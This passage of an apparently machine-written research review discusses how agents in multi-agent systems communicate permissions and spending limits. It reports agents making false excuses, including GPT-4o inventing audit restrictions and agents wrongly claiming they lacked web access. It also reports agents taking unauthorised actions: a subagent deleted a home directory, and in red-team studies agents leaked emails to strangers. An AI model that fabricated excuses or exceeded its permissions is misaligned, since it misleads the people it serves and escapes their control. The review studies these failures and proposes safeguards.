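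Results on other undisclosed facts apply only partly to permissions and limits. Agents in HiddenBench kept quiet about facts that would have changed the group's decision, so it would not be surprising if agents also kept quiet about their limits. But those facts mattered from the start, whereas a 400-dollar limit is irrelevant until someone suggests that A buy something more expensive. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, similarly notes that the permissions an agent needs depend on the plan it chooses. An agent might therefore say nothing about its limits while the group is planning and mention them as soon as it sees its own part, which may or may not be early enough.

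Agents may also not mention their limits because they treat them as confidential. For these reasons, HiddenBench's percentages poorly predict how often agents would disclose a limit. Its most successful remedy made each agent's first message include all its facts. That remedy should transfer better to limits, since software could add the agent's known limits to the message.

### Limits that agents get wrong or fail to pass on

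There is better evidence that agents misjudge their own limits. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in which agents represented different people or organisations, and each had documents, tools and credentials that the others could not see. One agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages with a short script. False reports of this kind led whole groups to stop trying. The researchers found no case in which an agent checked a partner's factual claim against a source, so the whole group could easily come to believe one agent's mistake about itself.

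Similarly, *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) reports that the models it tested often misjudged which tasks they could do without tools. This is different from misjudging a permission, but an agent that makes one mistake may well make the other.

An agent can also be wrong about its limit because another agent failed to pass it on. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents 600 ordinary office tasks in which the user had reserved certain actions for later approval. For example, a team had to check supplier payments and prepare a batch without issuing any, although it had the tools to issue them. Nobody attacked the teams or encouraged them to break the rules.

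| How the agents worked | Tasks with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|
| One agent alone | At most 1% |
| A network of equals | 0.7% |
| Supervisors who passed work down | 11.7% |
| The same, with one level of supervisors | 2.7% |
| The same, with three levels | 19.8% |

The deeper hierarchies also had more agents and more handoffs, so depth itself may not be the cause. A supervisor that leaves out a limit may assume the worker already knows it, or it may simply drop the limit while summarising. The experiment recorded where limits disappeared but not what the supervisors believed.

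Xu and colleagues mention an incident from July 2026 in which a user asked an agent in OpenAI's Codex to clean up one project folder, but a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. According to OpenAI, the agent had full access to the file system, which the user's request had not authorised. The access controls were therefore much looser than the user's permission, and a partner agent that looked only at the controls would have overestimated what the user had permitted.

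*MasDrift* tests two remedies for unauthorised actions. In the first, software compares every pending action with the user's original request. This reduced unauthorised actions for every model and lowered the task completion rate by 1.6 percentage points. In the second, each agent passes a policy to the next and may tighten it but not loosen it, which blocked up to 54.5% of the actions the tasks required. Checking actions against the original request seems much safer than relying on a limit that agents relay to one another.

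An agent that passes on a limit may still describe it too weakly. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one agent reviewed a request, a second wrote a handoff note and a third acted on the note. In one example, the reviewer noticed that a security approval was missing. The second agent's note described the approval as a formality that should not hold up the deadline, and the third agent asked to send the file.

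The researchers then replayed 64 handoff notes, most of which had lost the force of the original warning. Agents chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. When the researchers restored the full warning, none did. A full warning had four parts:

- the action must stop
- a particular condition is unmet
- a named person or office can resolve it
- the agent can take a particular alternative in the meantime

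Without the first part, agents still chose a forbidden action in 7.0% of runs. Leaving out any one of the other parts made no difference to the actions. The 85.2% is partly a product of the design, because agents were instructed not to treat mere caveats as obstacles. Even so, the result suggests that A should tell B what the limit means for B's action, as in "I cannot order this half unless the manager approves it, so hold your order", rather than say only "I have a spending limit" and leave B to work out what follows.

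### What agent cards and tool descriptions make known

Deployed agents can learn something about each other without asking. Two common standards are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to one another. According to *SoK*, a review of trust and authorisation by Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), an agent using these standards first retrieves a description of the tool or agent it can call. An agent's description is called an agent card. Both kinds of description can list functions and constraints.

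Ye and Tan (2026) point out in *Agent Contracts* that neither standard specifies how much an agent may consume. A's card could therefore list "place purchase orders" without the 400-dollar limit, which would give B a documented reason to make the second mistake. Shekkizhar and colleagues likewise call for structured fields that describe capabilities, the origin of information and what an agent may disclose.

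Ye and Tan compared eight popular frameworks for building agents. All of them let developers cap the number of steps and the running time, but none had the formal budgets they propose. In one deployment in late 2025, two agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill. The developers had set no budget or stopping condition.

In Ye and Tan's proposal, each agent has a contract that states its permitted skills, its budget for each resource, its time limit and what counts as success. The agent can check at any time how much it has used, which should prevent some mistakes about its own limit. If it hands work to others, their budgets must fit within its own. For example, if agent A has 400 dollars and gives a subagent 150, A has 250 left, and a card that still lists 400 is wrong.

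Some descriptions of agents are wrong from the start because they are too general. *CADMAS-CTX* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that makes short edits well but fails at long debugging jobs. A card that lists "coding" doesn't show this difference, and partners that rely on it will assign some jobs badly. The paper instead proposes keeping separate records for different kinds of task, and delegating a task only when there is enough evidence that a partner is better at that kind. Developers could record refusals the same way.

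### When a published card becomes common knowledge

A published card's contents become common knowledge only if each agent has reason to believe that the other has read the card and that it is current and true.

Of these conditions, developers are most likely to take for granted that an agent has read its partner's card. Shekkizhar and colleagues gave agents a directory of their partners, but many agents never contacted anyone. Whether an agent contacted a partner depended largely on whether the task description named the documents that the partner held. If A can't tell whether B has opened its card, A is in the position described in the fourth mistake, even if B has read every line. B could remove this doubt by citing the version of the card its plan relies on.

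A card can also go out of date between reading and acting. Shekkizhar and colleagues saw agents act on approvals that had already lapsed. The more closely permissions follow circumstances, the harder this problem becomes. Shi and colleagues argue that fixed permissions are unsafe because an agent that has read something misleading keeps all its powers. They propose to permit an action only when this ratio is high enough:

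```
safety margin = (trust in the agent's information × trust in its plan) / risk of the action
```

Suppose the two trust scores are both 0.9 and the risk of an order is 0.5. The margin is 0.9 × 0.9 / 0.5, or about 1.6. If A reads a web page of unknown origin, trust in A's information might fall to 0.5 and the margin to 0.9. With a threshold of 1, the system would then block an order it would have allowed before A read the page. This may well be safer, but B cannot see what A has read and so cannot predict the change. An organisation that adopts such rules needs to publish the current decision as well as the rule.

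Whether a card is accurate depends partly on where its contents come from. The purchasing system can copy the limit it enforces onto the card, so neither A nor its developer has to describe it correctly. Nobody can copy trained refusals onto a card this way. Shi and colleagues also prove that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether the agent would ever try to break a given set of permissions. This limits what a card can certify about an agent's conduct, but a purchasing system can still reject an order above 400 dollars.

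Another approach is to have agents establish common knowledge, or something close to it, by talking. Song, Hu and colleagues propose this in *Who Knows Who Knows?*, a short paper in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). In their planned experiment, agents have to work out the colour of a key and then unlock a door together. They count a fact as approximately common knowledge when three conditions hold:

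1. The agents agree about the fact and about what the others believe.
2. They have acknowledged this to each other, in messages such as "I know that you know".
3. Nobody has changed a belief for at least three turns.

One group of agents would talk freely, a second would have to state what they believe about the key, and a third would also have to state what the others believe and acknowledge it. Song and colleagues expect the third group to do best, but they report no measured results.

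Agents in the third group are told to make the acknowledgements that the researchers count as evidence of common knowledge, so the group's score could rise without any improvement in understanding. Every agent can also see a transcript of all the messages. In theory, that transcript already provides a public basis for common knowledge, so further rounds of "I know that you know" add little.

The first condition is probably the more useful part for limits. If B has to restate A's limit in its own words, A can notice a misreading before either of them orders. Checking whether the door opens would also test the method better than counting how often agents acknowledge each other.

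### Agents that misread who is in charge

Reports from the field show agents making a different kind of mistake about permissions. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents and trying to make them fail. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or the open model Kimi K2.5, and had email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual machines. Because the researchers were looking for weaknesses, the study can't be used to estimate how common the failures are.

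Agents ran commands for people who were not their owners, and one gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. Another refused to reveal a social security number but then forwarded the whole email that contained it. Shapira and colleagues attribute such failures partly to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a coherent picture of whom an agent serves, who else is involved and what it owes each of them. Agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most recently, urgently or forcefully.

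The agents also lacked a reliable model of their own limits. They could install software and rewrite their own instructions, but often failed to recognise when a task was beyond them or when to ask their owner. Some turned a brief request into an endless background process.

Nested beliefs explain little of why an agent hands over its owner's emails to a stranger. The agent is wrong about who may give it orders. It would hand over the emails even if it correctly believed that the stranger knew nothing about its limits. A correct belief about the stranger's authority would stop it, whatever it thinks the stranger knows. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* distinguishes information that may inform a decision from information that grants authority. If B writes that the manager is in a hurry, A learns something about the manager but gains no permission to exceed its limit.

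In one incident, an agent called Ash announced that it would reply "silently via email only" but posted the reply in a public channel. Shapira and colleagues note that agents often lost track of which channels were visible to whom. Such mistakes could make an agent misjudge whether others have read about a limit.

Another incident is relevant to the second of the four mistakes. Two agents, Doug and Mira, had the same owner and ran on the same model. A researcher asked each of them separately to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. They discovered the difference only when they later posted summaries of their work. Doug then warned Mira, and the two agreed to be more cautious. If Doug had predicted from its own refusal that Mira would also refuse, it would have been wrong, even though Mira was nearly a copy of it.

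### What to disclose, and to whom

If A and B work for the same factory, A loses almost nothing by telling B its limit, and B can plan around it. Reid and colleagues analyse risks only in settings like this, where one organisation controls all the agents. They still list wrong assumptions about what other agents know as one of six main ways such systems can fail.

An outside partner may use the same information against A. A seller that knows A can spend 400 dollars has little reason to offer the part for 350. In the market scenarios of Shekkizhar and colleagues, buyers' agents routinely revealed their private spending policies to sellers. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) found that in markets of language-model agents, too little information can prevent trades that would benefit both sides, but more detail can intensify competition over the gains.

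Deciding whether to disclose resembles the earlier decision about ordering. Suppose disclosure leaves A 20 better off if the partner is honest and 60 worse off if the partner is hostile. A should disclose only if it thinks the probability that the partner is honest is at least 60/(20 + 60), or three quarters.

A can often lower this threshold by revealing less. *MNC* (2026) proposes that an agent share the usable consequence of a private fact and withhold the reason. For example, a scheduling agent can pass on a time that suits its user without explaining why other times do not. Likewise, A can tell B that it cannot place this order and leave out the 400-dollar figure. *Loyal Agents* (2026) similarly instructs agents to share only the minimum accurate detail that a task requires.

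Partial answers can still reveal the limit if a partner asks for enough of them. If a seller knows only that A's limit is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024, it can find the exact limit with ten yes-or-no questions, first asking whether A could pay $513 and then halving the remaining range each time. One version of *MNC* therefore takes earlier messages into account and restricts the total risk as well as the risk of each new message. When no message is both useful and safe enough, A and B could instead give their limits to a trusted broker, which would return a plan that respects both.

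Strict secrecy also causes problems. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) gives agents rules for dealing with a hostile stranger, including a rule against revealing that private information exists at all. These rules suit a negotiation with an unknown seller, but if A followed them with B, B would lack the information needed to avoid a useless half.

An agent that cannot satisfy all its instructions may invent a limit. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) describes how GPT-4o, under conflicting constraints, made up audit restrictions and technical faults instead of revealing the real obstacle. If A falsely told B that the supplier's website was down, B might order its half and expect A to order the rest tomorrow. The false excuse is worse than silence because it gives B a reason not to ask again. GPT-4o is an old model by now, but developers can make such excuses less likely from any model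 by permitting a plain refusal that gives no reason.

The same considerations apply to safety limits, with more at stake. An honest partner needs to know whether A will carry out a particular step, but a hostile one could use a detailed list of A's refusals to reword a request or ask a different agent to carry out the forbidden step. It therefore seems sensible to publish broad categories of refusal and answer questions about specific steps only for partners whose identity the system has confirmed.

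### An experiment that could separate the four mistakes

Researchers could test most of this with a shopping task. Two agents, A and B, have to buy paint and brushes for the same job. They gain 10 each if they get both items, but an agent that buys one item alone loses 20. A gets a discount on paint, so the obvious plan is for A to buy the paint and B the brushes. But the job needs blue paint, which A cannot buy. They can still succeed by swapping roles. The agents talk, software locks their plan, and then they act.

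The experiment would vary two things independently. The first is the source of the limit: the shop's software rejects A's order, A's instructions forbid it, or the researchers have trained A's model to refuse it. A harmless item such as blue paint allows a fair comparison, because a model that already refuses to buy a dangerous chemical would refuse it in all three conditions.

The second variable is who knows about the limit. In the private condition, the researchers tell only A. In the shared condition, they tell each agent separately, without saying that the other knows. In the public condition, they post the limit in a channel where each agent can see that the other has read it. For trained refusals, they would add a condition in which they tell neither agent, to test whether A can predict its own behaviour.

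Three more conditions would replace the limit with an ordinary fact that has the same effect, such as A's supplier having run out of blue paint. If agents mention the shortage more readily than the limit, results from HiddenBench and similar tests do not fully apply to such limits.

The main measure is whether A mentions the obstacle before the software locks the plan. The researchers should also record whether B asks, which plan they choose and whether they get both items. They should put any questions about beliefs to separate copies of the agents with the same history, since a question is itself a prompt. Each mistake then has its own test:

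| Mistake | Test |
|---|---|
| A assumes that B knows. | Ask a copy of A what B knows. Then tell A that B has not heard of the limit, and see whether it gives more warnings. |
| B assumes that A has the same permissions. | Change B's permissions but not A's, and see whether B's predictions about A change. |
| A misjudges its own limit. | Ask a copy of A whether its order will succeed, and compare the answer with what happens. |
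| A does not know that B knows. | Compare the shared and public conditions, in which both agents know the limit but differ in what they know about each other. |

The last test needs additional runs in which the notice lifts an earlier ban, because this gap in A's knowledge is most harmful when A is free to act. The researchers would need just under 100 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in disclosure from 50% to 70%, so the nine combinations of source and knowledge and the three comparison conditions would take about 1,100 runs for each pair of models. The researchers should test both pairs of copies and pairs from different developers, since a copy may guess its partner's limits correctly without being told them.

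Finally, half the runs could present B as a supplier's agent instead of a colleague. Otherwise, an agent would get the highest score by telling everyone everything, even sellers who want to know how much it can spend.
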